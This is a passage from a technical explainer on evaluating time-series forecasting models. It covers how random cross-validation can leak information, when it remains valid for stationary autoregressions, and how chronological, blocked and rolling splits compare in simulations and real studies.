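The hold-out figure, in turn, applies to a model that is never refitted. Suppose an analyst refitted model A after every observation and it detected the new level from a single value. Its squared error would be 17.01 at observation 101, then 1 + 1/1, 1 + 1/2 and so on, for an average of 1.21 over the second regime, which would beat model B. No real tree could reliably detect a break that quickly, but frequent refitting can recover much of the lost accuracy.

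### Fuel use on an icebreaker

The icebreaker study by Chittamuru and colleagues shows how large the difference can be with real data. They used about 3.88 million records, taken once per second, and compared a random 80:20 split with one that trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest. They tested three models on each split. Ridge regression is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Error is given as root mean squared error (RMSE), in litres of fuel per hour.

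| Model | R², random | R², chronological | RMSE, random | RMSE, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17.4 | 187.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23.1 | 169.0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |

The random split ranked the random forest first and ridge regression last of these three, and the chronological split reversed the order. Chittamuru and colleagues repeated the random split with ten different seeds, and the RMSE's standard deviation was below 0.08 litres per hour for every model. Repeating the split did not remove the bias, because all ten splits placed test records next to training records taken a second earlier or later.

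The models predict fuel use from conditions at the same moment, including the ship's speed, its draft (how deep it sits in the water), the wind and the waves. They don't use earlier fuel readings. This isn't forecasting in the strict sense, and an operator planning a voyage would also need weather forecasts. Near-duplicate records can explain the gap, but overlapping windows can't, because the models use no lagged inputs.

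Near-duplicates may not explain the whole fall in R², because the later data also differed from the earlier data. Chittamuru and colleagues examined the tree models' errors on a separate, final test period. The ship's draft stayed at 5.995 metres throughout this period, although it had varied in training and was among the three most influential inputs for both tree models. Tree models also can't predict values outside the range in their training data. The fall in R² therefore reflects both the loss of leaked information and real difficulty adapting to new conditions. Ridge regression improved on both measures, so the later period may have been easier for a linear model.

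The study's blocked results need careful reading because R² and RMSE can give conflicting impressions. Within-block splits produced a negative average R² for nearly every combination of model and inputs, including −12.2 for ridge regression and −2.8 for a physical formula with only three coefficients. Yet their RMSE was often the lowest of the three time-ordered schemes. For XGBoost with both available speed measurements, RMSE was 59 litres per hour with within-block splits, 72 with blocked cross-validation and 86 with growing windows.

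Within-block splits can give a negative R² because the data vary little within each short test stretch, which lowers R² even if the RMSE stays the same, as in the Great Moderation example. Chittamuru and colleagues cite the physical formula as evidence for this explanation, because a model with three coefficients has little capacity to overfit. A negative R² under these splits is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad, and a low RMSE is little guide to how accurately the model would predict a different voyage.

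The choice of split also affected tuning, in which the analyst selects a model's settings by their cross-validated error. With speed over ground as the only speed input, XGBoost had an RMSE of 90 on the final test period after tuning with growing windows and 161 after tuning with blocked cross-validation. With another set of inputs, the choice of scheme changed the RMSE by only 8. Li explains that leakage can do extra harm during tuning because picking the best score among many settings favours those that benefit most from the leak.

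### Rainfall and temperature forecasts

*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether it would rain the next day at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh, using more than 600,000 daily records. One random forest received only the station and the date, while another also received recent rainfall and long-run averages. The benchmark was climatology, the historical frequency of rain at that station and time of year. For the chronological test, the models trained on data up to 1999 and forecast from 2005 onwards.

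| AUC | Random split | Future years |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| Random forest, station and date only | 0.889 | 0.835 |
| Random forest with recent rainfall | 0.883 | 0.879 |

The model whose inputs included no recent weather scored best under the random split but did worse than climatology on future years. When one station's record for a given day was in the test set, about 80% of the other stations' records for that day were in the training set. Because wet weather usually covers several stations at once, the model could learn from those records that a particular date had been wet, which gave it its advantage under the random split.

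Alve and colleagues checked this explanation by giving a date-only model the average rainfall at the other stations on the day it had to predict. This raised its AUC on future years from 0.849 to 0.921. The random forest with recent rainfall lost almost nothing under the chronological split, apparently because its more useful inputs left little to gain from looking up the date.

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on whether analysts should cut windows before or after splitting the data. Albelali and Ahmed trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, on 1,462 daily temperatures, using ten contiguous folds and running each configuration ten times. At a lag step of 2, the average RMSE was 2.09 when they split the data first and 1.68 when they cut the windows first, an apparent improvement of 19%. The apparent improvement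 was largest at a lag step of 3, where the RMSE fell 21%, from 2.89 to 2.30. At a lag step of 1, it was between 4% and 7%.

Shared values probably don't explain all of this difference. At a lag step of 2, the runs that split first had a standard deviation of 0.47, more than the difference of 0.40 between the two averages. Each fold contained about 146 days and the windows covered ten, so only windows near the edge of a fold could contain values from both sides. Splitting first also discards the windows that cross an edge, so the two versions were tested on slightly different days. When Albelali and Ahmed used a single chronological split, which has only one edge between training and test data, the order of the steps changed the RMSE by less than 3% in either direction.

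### Separating time order from training size

Unlike random cross-validation, a growing window excludes later data from training, but it also gives its early models smaller training sets. Some of the increase in error could come from the smaller training sets alone.

*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compares random and chronological splits that have the same number of training and test items. It measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Random splits gave scores about 1 to 6.5 times as high as chronological ones, and the ratios were largest for flexible models with many inputs. In one case, matching the sizes reduced the ratio from 2.72 to 1.75. The ratios are unstable because the chronological scores were close to zero. One ratio of 28.9 came from a chronological score of 0.001.

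Roth applied a similar control to public data sets, most of them from the repository OpenML. The experiment compared a growing window in date order with one that had the same training and test sizes but shuffled rows, so any systematic difference between the two comes from time order. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, shuffling raised the AUC by an average of 0.023. The average change was −0.006 on 92 sets of currency prices, where Roth expected no effect because past prices do little to predict future ones. It was 0.002 on 23 data sets whose time columns turned out not to record dates.

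The gap averaged 0.023 but varied widely. It was positive in only eight of the 14 data sets (57%), barely more than the seven expected by chance. It was 0.03 for electricity prices and for a drug directory, and 0.02 for road safety. For credit-card fraud it was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 in the full set of 284,000. If the average includes the 0.12 figure, this one data set accounts for more than a third of it.

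These are classification tasks with few of the features that make forecasting prone to leakage, such as lagged inputs and overlapping targets. Roth warns that the inflation could be substantially larger in forecasting systems with these features. The experiment still suggests that knowing data has timestamps is not enough to judge the size of the bias, and that unadjusted comparisons with a growing window can exaggerate it.

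## When is random cross-validation valid for a time series?

Random cross-validation can be accurate for a stationary series if the model uses only earlier values of that series and includes enough lags to leave its errors uncorrelated. This is the main result of Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo's *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (2018). They say that machine learning models very often meet the condition on the errors because they tend to be more flexible than the series requires.

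### How the argument works

The analyst first turns the series into rows, each with a target and its lagged inputs. A regression method treats each row as a separate case, so the analyst can remove any row and still fit the model to the others. Bergmeir (2013), in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, points out that some traditional methods, such as exponential smoothing, don't allow this because they need every past value to compute the next.

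Now write the target as yₜ = mₜ + εₜ, where mₜ is the best possible forecast from past values and εₜ is a shock with variance σ². Let ŷₜ be the forecast from a model fitted without row t. Lusompa expands the expected squared error on that row, which simplifies to

E(yₜ − ŷₜ)² = σ² + E(mₜ − ŷₜ)² − 2E(εₜŷₜ)

The first term is unavoidable noise, and the second is the model's distance from the best forecast. The third term is zero for a future row, because nothing in the training data depends on a shock that hasn't happened yet. Cross-validation is therefore accurate if the first two terms are the same for held-out rows as for future rows, and the third is close to zero for held-out rows.

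The first two terms match if the series is stationary. The shocks then have the same variance at every date, and the inputs and target have the same joint distribution. (The training sets must also be nearly as large as the full data set.)

The third term depends on the errors. A linear model's forecast for row t combines that row's inputs, which predate εₜ, with coefficients estimated from other rows. Each training row j affects the coefficients through the product of its inputs and its shock εⱼ. If row j is later than row t, its inputs may contain yₜ and therefore εₜ. But εⱼ is a new shock with mean zero whatever came before it, so row j's contribution is uncorrelated with εₜ. If row j is earlier, εₜ is the new shock and the same reasoning applies.

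This reasoning requires each shock to have mean zero given all earlier ones. For normally distributed shocks, this is the same as being uncorrelated, but in general it is stronger. The cancellation is also only approximate, because the coefficients also depend on the sum of squared inputs, which includes εₜ through later rows. This causes the small-sample bias that Lusompa identified. Lusompa notes that Bergmeir and colleagues assume the third term is approximately zero, and warns that the bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one cross-validation selects.

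The bias disappears in long series. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) also proves that k-fold cross-validation is consistent for time series. In the proof, the distribution of the data in every fold converges to the same limit.

### An AR(2) example

Suppose the series follows

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.3yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

with independent normal shocks of variance 1. A model with two lags can match this process, so in a long series its errors are simply the shocks, and its MSE is 1. A model with three lags also satisfies the condition, since its third coefficient can be zero.

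A model with one lag has a best coefficient of 0.71 and an MSE of 1.10. Because it omits the second lag, its errors have a correlation of −0.21 one step apart and 0.19 two steps apart. The later error in a pair is partly predictable from the earlier one, so the third term no longer cancels.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the same asymmetry. Overfitted models leave no autocorrelation in their errors, but underfitted models leave some, which causes cross-validation to underestimate the true error. For the same reason, *lassopack* (2019), a paper on software for penalised regression, describes k-fold cross-validation as suitable for autoregressions with too many lags, provided that they are not badly misspecified in other ways.

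Having too few lags does little harm in this example. Random cross-validation understates the one-lag model's MSE by approximately 1.9/n, where n is the length of the series. With 200 observations, that is about 0.009, or less than 1% of the MSE. A linear model with one coefficient has little capacity to exploit correlated errors. The large biases in the icebreaker and rainfall studies came from flexible models whose inputs made it easier to match test observations to near-duplicates in the training data.

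### The simulations

Bergmeir and colleagues also tested the result on simulated data. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, they generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. These were an AR(3), a moving average of the current and previous shocks, and a seasonal autoregression with a 12-month lag, based on monthly accidental deaths in the United States. When the model was correctly specified, K-fold cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a test on the final part of the series. It also compared well with random folds with neighbouring observations removed.

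Cerqueira and colleagues object that this comparison favours cross-validation, which averages over several test sets, while the final hold-out uses only one. They repeated the experiment with more schemes and a rule-based regression model with five lags. Cross-validation again generally beat the single hold-out, but it did not always beat rolling schemes:

- For the AR(3), growing windows with a gap ranked best on average, and repeated holdout also ranked above cross-validation.
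- For the moving average, the cross-validation schemes ranked best and the growing and sliding windows ranked worst.
- For the seasonal process, the schemes ranked close together. (Five lags can't capture a 12-month dependence, so this model was underfitted.)

Bergmeir and colleagues argued that using all the data matters most when a series is short. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the performance estimates.

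### A residual check

The R function CVar cross-validates an autoregressive model, by default a neural network with ten random folds, and then applies a Ljung–Box test to the residuals. The test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ²/(n − k)

where rₖ is the correlation between residuals k steps apart and the sum runs over the first h lags. If the residuals are uncorrelated, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so a large value is evidence of correlation. The function's documentation, by Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, warns that after a significant result the cross-validated errors may be too low and should not be used. The post that introduced the function, republished as R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), was less careful. It said that cross-validation could be applied to any model whose predictors are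 lagged values of the response.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, especially in a short series. Suppose the one-lag model's residual correlations equal their theoretical values of −0.21 and 0.19. With 200 observations, Q over the first two lags is about 17, well above the 5% critical value of 6.0. With 50 observations, Q is only about 4.5, so the test would not reject the model, even though the bias is four times as large, at about 3% of the MSE. CVar's default of 24 lags makes this worse by adding many correlations close to zero.

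### Stationary series in practice

Bergmeir and Benítez tested whether random folds cause harm in practice on 80 simulated series and 29 real ones, including laser measurements, petrol prices and tunnel traffic. They held out the final 20% of each series to represent future data and used the rest to estimate the error of four models (a linear autoregression, a lasso regression, a neural network and a support vector machine). The table shows how much the median RMSE on the final 20% exceeded each scheme's estimate. "Last block" is a single test on the last fifth of the estimation data.

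| Series | Random 5-fold | Blocked 5-fold | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated, 1–5 lags | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 40 simulated, 10–30 lags | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 29 real | 6.1% | 4.6% | 6.0% |

All the estimates were slightly too low. Leakage from random folds can't be the main reason, because testing on the last block gave almost the same result on the real series. With some other error measures, the estimates were too high. Bergmeir, whose 2013 doctoral thesis reprints the study, concludes that the bias depended much more on the error measure than on the splitting scheme.

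Cross-validation's advantage was that its estimates varied less than those from the last block. The spread differed significantly between random cross-validation and last-block evaluation in five of 12 combinations of data and error measure, but in none between random and blocked cross-validation. The advantage seems to come from averaging over five test sets, because estimates from a single random fold also varied widely. A rolling evaluation with several test periods could have the same benefit.

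Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical harm from random cross-validation, but they had excluded every real series that failed a test for stationarity, and they expected cross-validation to work badly on such series. Their finding therefore doesn't extend to series with breaks. They still recommended blocked cross-validation, because it avoids most of the theoretical problem and has few drawbacks.

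### Outside predictors and overlapping targets

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* limits the result to models without outside predictors. Lusompa shows that, even with such predictors, the small-sample bias would be zero if the shocks were unpredictable both from each other and from the predictors at every date, including future ones. This condition is rarely realistic because many predictors respond to the series itself, as when a central bank changes interest rates in response to inflation. A model based on outside predictors may also omit the series' own lags and so leave correlated errors, and a slow-moving predictor can help a flexible model identify neighbouring rows.

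Forecasts several steps ahead can break the condition even when the model is correct. For an AR(1) with mean zero, the value two steps ahead is

yₜ₊₂ = ρ²yₜ + ρεₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂

The forecast error is ρεₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂, and the next row's error also contains εₜ₊₂. With ρ = 0.5, errors in neighbouring rows have a correlation of 0.4. A Ljung–Box test would therefore tend to reject a correct model, and adding more lags would not help. For correlated errors in general, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) suggests a gap around each test observation. Here a gap of one row on each side removes the overlap.

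### Breaks

The argument relies on stationarity to make the first two terms of the expansion the same for held-out rows as for future rows. A structural break makes these terms differ, which can happen even if the errors are uncorrelated.

Suppose the shock variance of an AR(1) rises from 3 to 12 halfway through the series and stays there, while the coefficients don't change. Random cross-validation tests on both halves equally and estimates an MSE of about 7.5, but the model's future MSE will be 12. If the variance had fallen from 12 to 3, the estimate would still be 7.5, this time far too high. The Ljung–Box test is no help in either case because the errors remain uncorrelated. (It may still reject the model by accident, since it assumes a constant variance.)

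A change in level makes the residuals correlated, but often too weakly for the test to detect. In the earlier example, an AR(1) with ρ = 0.5 and a shock variance of 3 has a mean that rises from 2 to 4, with 100 observations on each side of the break. A one-lag model fitted to the whole series has a coefficient of about 0.6, because the shift in level makes the series look more persistent than it is. The model's MSE is 3.2, compared with 3 for a model with the right parameters in each regime. Its residual correlations are at most 0.05, while chance alone often produces values of up to 0.14 in a series of this length.

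As in the earlier 200-observation example, the random cross-validation estimate stays accurate as long as the new mean lasts. If the mean later rises to 6, the MSE will be about 4.5, and no test on the existing residuals could have detected that second break.

Random cross-validation therefore doesn't always overstate performance. When an autoregression with enough lags makes one-step forecasts of a stationary series, theory and simulations suggest that any overstatement is small. When errors are correlated, an analyst can often detect the problem and reduce it by adding lags or leaving a gap between the training and test data. When the process changes, the estimate can be too low or too high, and neither remedy corrects it. The result for stationary series also depends on the future resembling the past, which analysts can't check in advance. On real non-stationary series, Cerqueira and colleagues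 found that splits that preserve time order gave more accurate estimates.

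## Which split comes closest to the error a forecaster later makes?

To compare splitting schemes, researchers treat the last part of a known series as the future, as Bergmeir and Benítez did. They use each scheme to estimate a model's error from the earlier part, then refit the model to all of that part and measure its actual error on the last part. The difference between the estimated and actual errors shows how far off the scheme was. Researchers repeat this on many series because the last part of any one series may happen to be easy to forecast.

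A scheme's bias is its average miss, which is negative when the estimates are too optimistic. Bias alone can mislead, because a scheme that is 10 points too high on half the series and 10 points too low on the other half has no bias but is wrong on every series. The mean squared miss includes both the bias and this scatter.

Schnaubelt used this design, as did Cerqueira and colleagues. They fitted each model once and left it unchanged throughout the last part of the series, which was 20% of the series in Schnaubelt's study and 30% in Cerqueira and colleagues'. Frequent refitting would make the task easier, as in the earlier 200-observation example.

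### Simulated series that keep changing

Schnaubelt published the larger simulation study in 2019. It uses autoregressions with 10,000 observations, of which the last 2,000 serve as the future. Two of the 11 processes are stationary. In the other nine, the level, the coefficients or the shock variance changes over time. For each process, Schnaubelt generated 1,000 series and tested eight schemes with a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network. Every model used the previous five values of the series as inputs.

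Six of the schemes used ten splits each, and the time-ordered ones always trained on at least 40% of the estimation data. The other two were single tests on the last 10% and the last 30% of that data. The error measure was the unexplained share of variance, 1 − R².

The table gives the results for linear regression in percentage points. "Miss" is the square root of the mean squared miss, so it has the same units as the bias. For random cross-validation on the stationary series, the mean squared miss was 0.00031, and its square root is 1.8 points. The table omits blocked cross-validation with a gap of five observations because its results were almost identical to those without a gap.

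| Scheme | Stationary: miss | Bias | Level jumps: miss | Bias | Coefficient jumps: miss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 1.8 | 0.0 | 16.1 | −10.2 | 13.4 | −1.9 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1.8 | +0.2 | 10.6 | −2.8 | 12.7 | +0.1 |
| Growing window | 1.9 | +0.4 | 10.5 | −1.1 | 11.2 | +0.4 |
| Sliding window | 1.9 | +0.4 | 10.6 | −1.9 | 11.2 | +0.2 |
| Rolling origin | 2.0 | +0.1 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
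| Last 30% | 2.1 | 0.0 | 12.8 | −0.9 | 9.9 | −0.4 |
| Last 10% | 3.0 | +0.2 | 10.4 | −0.7 | 8.5 | +0.2 |

On stationary series, random cross-validation estimated later forecast error as accurately as any other scheme, as theory predicts for autoregressions with enough lags. The single test on the last 10% of the data was the least accurate because it used the fewest test observations.

When the level jumped, random cross-validation understated the unexplained share by about 10 points, compared with 2.8 for blocked cross-validation and 1.1 for the growing window. Much of this difference probably comes from R² rather than from the forecasts. The regression fits six coefficients to 7,200 observations in every fold, so whether the held-out tenth is random or contiguous hardly affects the fit. But it does affect the spread of the test values, because a random fold contains every level the series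 has passed through, while a contiguous fold contains only a few.

For example, suppose the MSE is 1 in every fold, the variance within a short stretch is 1.5, and changes in level raise the variance of the whole series to 1.7. The unexplained share is 1/1.5 = 67% in a contiguous fold and 1/1.7 = 59% in a random one. The estimates differ by 8 points although the forecasts are equally accurate. An analyst who compared MSEs instead would see a much smaller gap between random and blocked cross-validation for this model.

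When the level jumped, every scheme's estimate of the later error was further off for the random forest than for the linear regression. For the forest, the estimate was off by 22.5 points with random cross-validation, 17.3 with blocked cross-validation and 16.8 with a growing window. This is probably because the level in the last 2,000 observations sometimes moved outside the range of the training data, and tree models can't predict values outside that range.

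When coefficients jumped, the error estimates had little bias on average but missed by a lot on individual series. A jump can make a series easier or harder to predict, so the misses largely cancel out across 1,000 series. For an analyst with only one series, the blocked estimate would typically be off by almost 13 points. Testing on the last 10% was the most accurate scheme here, though it had been the worst on stationary series.

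Jumps in the shock variance barely affected random cross-validation. Its estimate missed by 2.1 points, the same as blocked cross-validation's and slightly less than the growing window's 2.3. This result also depends on the error measure. If the shock variance doubles, both the squared errors and the variance of the series double, so R² stays the same. The MSE does rise, as the earlier example of a variance break showed.

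These processes average about 100 small jumps per series. The estimation data contain about 80 of them and the last part about 20, so every scheme can use past jumps to estimate how much a typical jump raises the forecast error. A series with one large break has no earlier breaks to use this way. The simulations are therefore a better guide to gradual, continual change than to an event such as the pandemic.

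### Attainable fit, change and estimation error

Schnaubelt derives a formula that helps explain why the ranking changes from one process to the next. It applies to an AR(1) with mean zero whose coefficient φ changes slowly. Let u be the date as a fraction of the whole series, from 0 to 1. The model trains on a window of width b centred on date uₜ and forecasts at a later date uᵥ. If its fitted coefficient is φ̂, its expected squared error is

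σ² + (φ(uᵥ) − φ̂)² × V

where σ² is the shock variance and V is the variance of the series at uᵥ, equal to σ²/(1 − φ(uᵥ)²). Dividing by V, averaging over possible training sets and subtracting from 1 gives

R² ≈ φ(uᵥ)² − [φ(uᵥ) − φ(uₜ) + c]² − (1 − φ(uₜ)²)/(bT)

Here T is the length of the series, so bT is the number of training observations, and c is a correction for changes within the training window. The first term, the attainable fit, is the R² of a model that uses the true current coefficient. The second is the loss from training on a process that has since changed. The third is the estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows.

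The last two terms pull in opposite directions. Suppose φ has fallen steadily and is now 0.5. A window of the latest 100 observations is centred on a date when φ was 0.6, and a window of the latest 50 on a date when it was 0.55. Leaving out c, the two scores are:

- 100 observations: 0.25 − 0.010 − 0.006 = 0.234
- 50 observations: 0.25 − 0.0025 − 0.014 = 0.234

The shorter window has less error from change but more estimation error, and the two effects cancel out. If the same period contained ten times as many observations, the scores would be 0.239 and 0.246, and the shorter window would be better.

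Schnaubelt mainly uses the second term to explain why time-ordered schemes, which train on data close to the test dates, do well when coefficients change. But the first term matters more when the coefficients decay steadily. In one of the simulated processes, they lose 10% of their initial value over the series, as when the φ of an AR(1) falls from 0.6 to 0.54. In that AR(1), the attainable R² averages about 0.332 over the estimation data and 0.298 over the last part, a difference of 3.4 percentage points. The loss from outdated training data is only (0.576 − 0.546)², or 0.09 percentage points.

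The simulated biases fit this calculation. Random cross-validation understated the unexplained share by 3.2 points, blocked cross-validation by 3.0, the growing window by 1.8 and the test on the last 10% by 0.8. The bias was smaller when the test data were more recent. Blocked cross-validation does almost as badly as random cross-validation because both give the oldest observations as much weight as the newest, and the series was easier to predict early on.

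### How much change, and how long a series?

Schnaubelt varied the speed of this decay for linear regression and found three ranges:

- If the coefficients lost less than about 6% over the series, every scheme except the last-block test had a similar mean squared miss.
- Between about 6% and 18%, the growing window and the rolling origin were the most accurate.
- Above about 18%, the test on the last 10% was the most accurate.

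These thresholds apply only to linear decay in series of 10,000 observations. When the task was to predict whether the series would rise or fall, time-ordered schemes did better only once decay reached about 15%.

With the decay held at 10%, cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates for series shorter than about 2,000 observations, and the blocked version did especially well. A monthly series that starts in 1960 has about 800 observations, so analysts of economic data can't assume that preserving time order will give a more accurate estimate, at least when the change is this mild.

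Keeping the data in time order leaves less of it for training and testing, which is a problem in short series. In Schnaubelt's set-up, blocked cross-validation trains on 90% of the estimation data each time and tests on all of it. The growing window trains on 67% on average and tests only on the last 60%. Li proves that every validation scheme involves a trade-off between the amount of training data, the share of the series tested and how well it preserves time order.

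Cross-validation also did better when the coefficients followed a wave instead of a steady decline. Blocked cross-validation missed the forecaster's later error by 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the growing window and 7.0 for the test on the last 10%. When old conditions can return, old data are still useful, and the most recent stretch may be unrepresentative.

Across all nine changing processes, the differences were modest. With linear regression, the average rank among the eight schemes was 4.2 for the rolling origin, 4.3 for the growing window, 4.5 for blocked cross-validation and 5.2 for random cross-validation. Random cross-validation came last with all three models.

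### Stock returns

Schnaubelt then repeated the comparison on S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 replications used about five years of daily data on 250 randomly chosen companies. The models predicted whether a share would beat that day's median return, using its past returns over periods of 1 to 240 days.

Every scheme was too optimistic on average. For the random forest, random cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points, blocked cross-validation by 0.41, the growing window by 0.27 and the rolling origin by 0.17. The estimates were similarly scattered under each of these schemes, so bias accounts for most of the difference in accuracy.

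Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a bias of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their apparent skill. For logistic regression, a simpler linear method, the bias under random cross-validation was a smaller 0.50 points.

### Many kinds of real series

The stock data come from one market and one task. Cerqueira and colleagues (2020) tested 11 schemes on 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, each with at least 500 observations. They used a rule-based regression, a random forest and a penalised linear regression, and ranked the schemes on each series by the absolute difference between the estimated and actual RMSE. They used a statistical test to class 97 series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary.

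In May 2019, Cerqueira and colleagues released a preprint of the study that used only 62 series. The two versions report the same findings for non-stationary series but different findings for stationary ones.

| | 2019 preprint, 62 series | 2020 article, 174 series |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 31 series: random cross-validation best, repeated holdout second | 97 series: blocked cross-validation best, random cross-validation among the worst |
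| Non-stationary | 31 series: single and repeated holdout best, random cross-validation among the worst | 77 series: repeated holdout best, blocked cross-validation next, random cross-validation worst |

The larger study's result deserves more weight because it has three times as many stationary series. Still, the reversal shows that such rankings can be unstable. In the 2020 data, every scheme's rank varied widely from one series to the next, so an average over 31 series can easily change with the sample. The preference for repeated holdout on non-stationary series is better supported because it appeared in both versions.

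Random cross-validation did poorly on the real series classed as stationary, which seems to conflict with the simulations, where it did as well as any other scheme. Some of those 97 series may not have been stationary, because a statistical test can miss a change, especially in a short series. The models may also have left correlated errors on real data, which would violate an assumption of the theory for stationary series.

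The non-stationary group is also mixed. The test checks for any change in the mean, variance or autocorrelation, so a series can fail it because of a gradual trend as well as a structural break. Cerqueira and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to predict the best scheme from a series' characteristics. The tree first divided the series by kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, rather than by stationarity. Across all 174 series, blocked cross-validation was the most accurate scheme more often than any other.

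Whether a scheme overstates or understates the error also matters to an analyst who needs a cautious estimate. In the 2020 article, most schemes tended to overstate it. Random cross-validation tended to understate it, with or without gaps around the test observations, and so did rolling schemes that move forward one observation at a time. Cerqueira and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of large Twitter data sets in which random cross-validation was significantly worse than the blocked version, while the best cross-validation and time-ordered schemes did not differ significantly.

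### Choosing a model is a different task

So far the aim has been assessment, which means estimating how large a model's error will be. Analysts also use the same splits for selection, which means choosing the best of several models or settings. A scheme can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose three models have true MSEs of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average miss | Model chosen |
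|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True MSE | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | | |
| Scheme X | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Model 1 |
| Scheme Y | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.05 | Model 2 |

Scheme X badly understates every model's error, but by the same amount, so it still ranks the best model first. Scheme Y's estimates are much closer to the true errors, but it selects the wrong model.

Schnaubelt recommends a split with low bias for assessing a forecaster's error and one with low variance for selecting between forecasters. For selection, the relevant variance is that of the difference between the models' error estimates. If a test period is unusually hard for every candidate, all the estimates rise together and the choice stays the same. But the optimistic bias of random cross-validation often differs between models. In the icebreaker study, it was large for the tree models and absent for ridge regression, so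 the random split led to the wrong choice of model.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten schemes to choose among 50 autoregressive models on 3,111 series, most of them daily series from a forecasting competition. They picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The chosen models' errors were only 0.28% to 0.58% higher overall than those of the best models, though the gap was considerably larger on short series. With 50 similar candidates, many are nearly as good as the best one, so the choice of split matters less for selecting a model than for estimating its error.

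Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) found in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* that the validation scheme that best estimates forecast error can be the worst for choosing a model. They trained ten types of neural network on collections of series, 5,776 in all, and compared two validation schemes. The usual scheme holds out the last observations of every series. The alternative trains on some series and tests on the later values of others. They kept 30% of the series out of all training and selection, to imitate new products or customers that appear after the model is built.

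The usual method estimated error most accurately. Its estimates were off by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the six versions of the alternative, where 1 is the error of a simple seasonal forecast. But the models it selected had the worst average rank and the highest average error, 0.883 compared with 0.857 to 0.877. When all series were available from the start, the usual method was best at both estimating error and selecting models.

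One weather collection of only 21 series accounts for about 70% of the gap in forecast accuracy between the usual method and a single split by series. Cerqueira and colleagues did not test random splits over time, so their results are not direct evidence for choosing between random and blocked folds. The results do suggest that a validation split should imitate the change the model will face, which here is the arrival of new series.

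### Tuning macroeconomic models

*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), which forecasts how much share prices will fluctuate, still treats it as an open question whether k-fold cross-validation is suitable for tuning when the process generating the data changes. Retuning a model in every period of a rolling evaluation preserves time order but can take too much computing time.

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, compared the two approaches on US data. They forecast industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates for every month from 1980 to 2017, from one month to two years ahead. They trained each model only on earlier data and chose its settings again every two years.

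They made this choice in two ways. One was standard five-fold cross-validation on all the data available at the time. The other, which they call pseudo-out-of-sample validation, trained on the first 75% of those data and tested on the last 25%. Both final forecasts were therefore tested on later data and differed only in how they were tuned.

Five-fold cross-validation was at least as good for almost all variables and horizons. Among linear models, tuning on the last 25% lowered R² by about 1.4 percentage points relative to a standard formula that penalises extra coefficients, while five-fold cross-validation had almost no effect. The loss from tuning on the last 25% was statistically significant when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues analysed models with few inputs and models with many separately, but not when they combined the two groups.

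The last-25% method's weakness in forecasting industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate gap came mostly from recessions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better in recessions and smaller ones in expansions. Settings that suit a recent expansion can therefore fail when a recession begins, while five-fold cross-validation also averages over earlier recessions. Cross-validation had the same advantage in the simulations with wave-like coefficients.

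These results concern model selection rather than error estimation, so they don't contradict the evidence that time-ordered schemes estimate error better on changing series. The time-ordered method was also a single test on the latest data, and such tests were the noisiest schemes in Schnaubelt's simulations of stationary series. Repeated holdout or a growing window would have covered more of the past, including more recessions, and might have narrowed the gap.

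The evidence on recessions is also weaker than the sample size suggests. The comparison of linear models uses 91,200 forecast errors, but the United States had only five recessions between 1980 and 2017, and errors within the same recession are closely related. The data end before the pandemic, whose extreme values could have affected both methods of tuning.

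## How do the Great Recession and COVID-19 distort held-out error?

When a crisis falls in the test data, a few extreme months can contribute more to held-out error than years of ordinary ones. A crisis in the training data can also raise the error by leaving the model with parameters that no longer fit. A rolling evaluation with a growing window has both problems, because each test block later becomes training data.

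### A crisis in the test data

*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper on free forecasting software, gives an example using the monthly US unemployment rate. The software tuned and selected its models on data from 1948 to early 2010, then made one-month-ahead forecasts from 185 successive months, April 2010 to August 2025. The benchmark, a random-walk forecast that repeats the latest value, had an RMSE of 0.824 percentage points.

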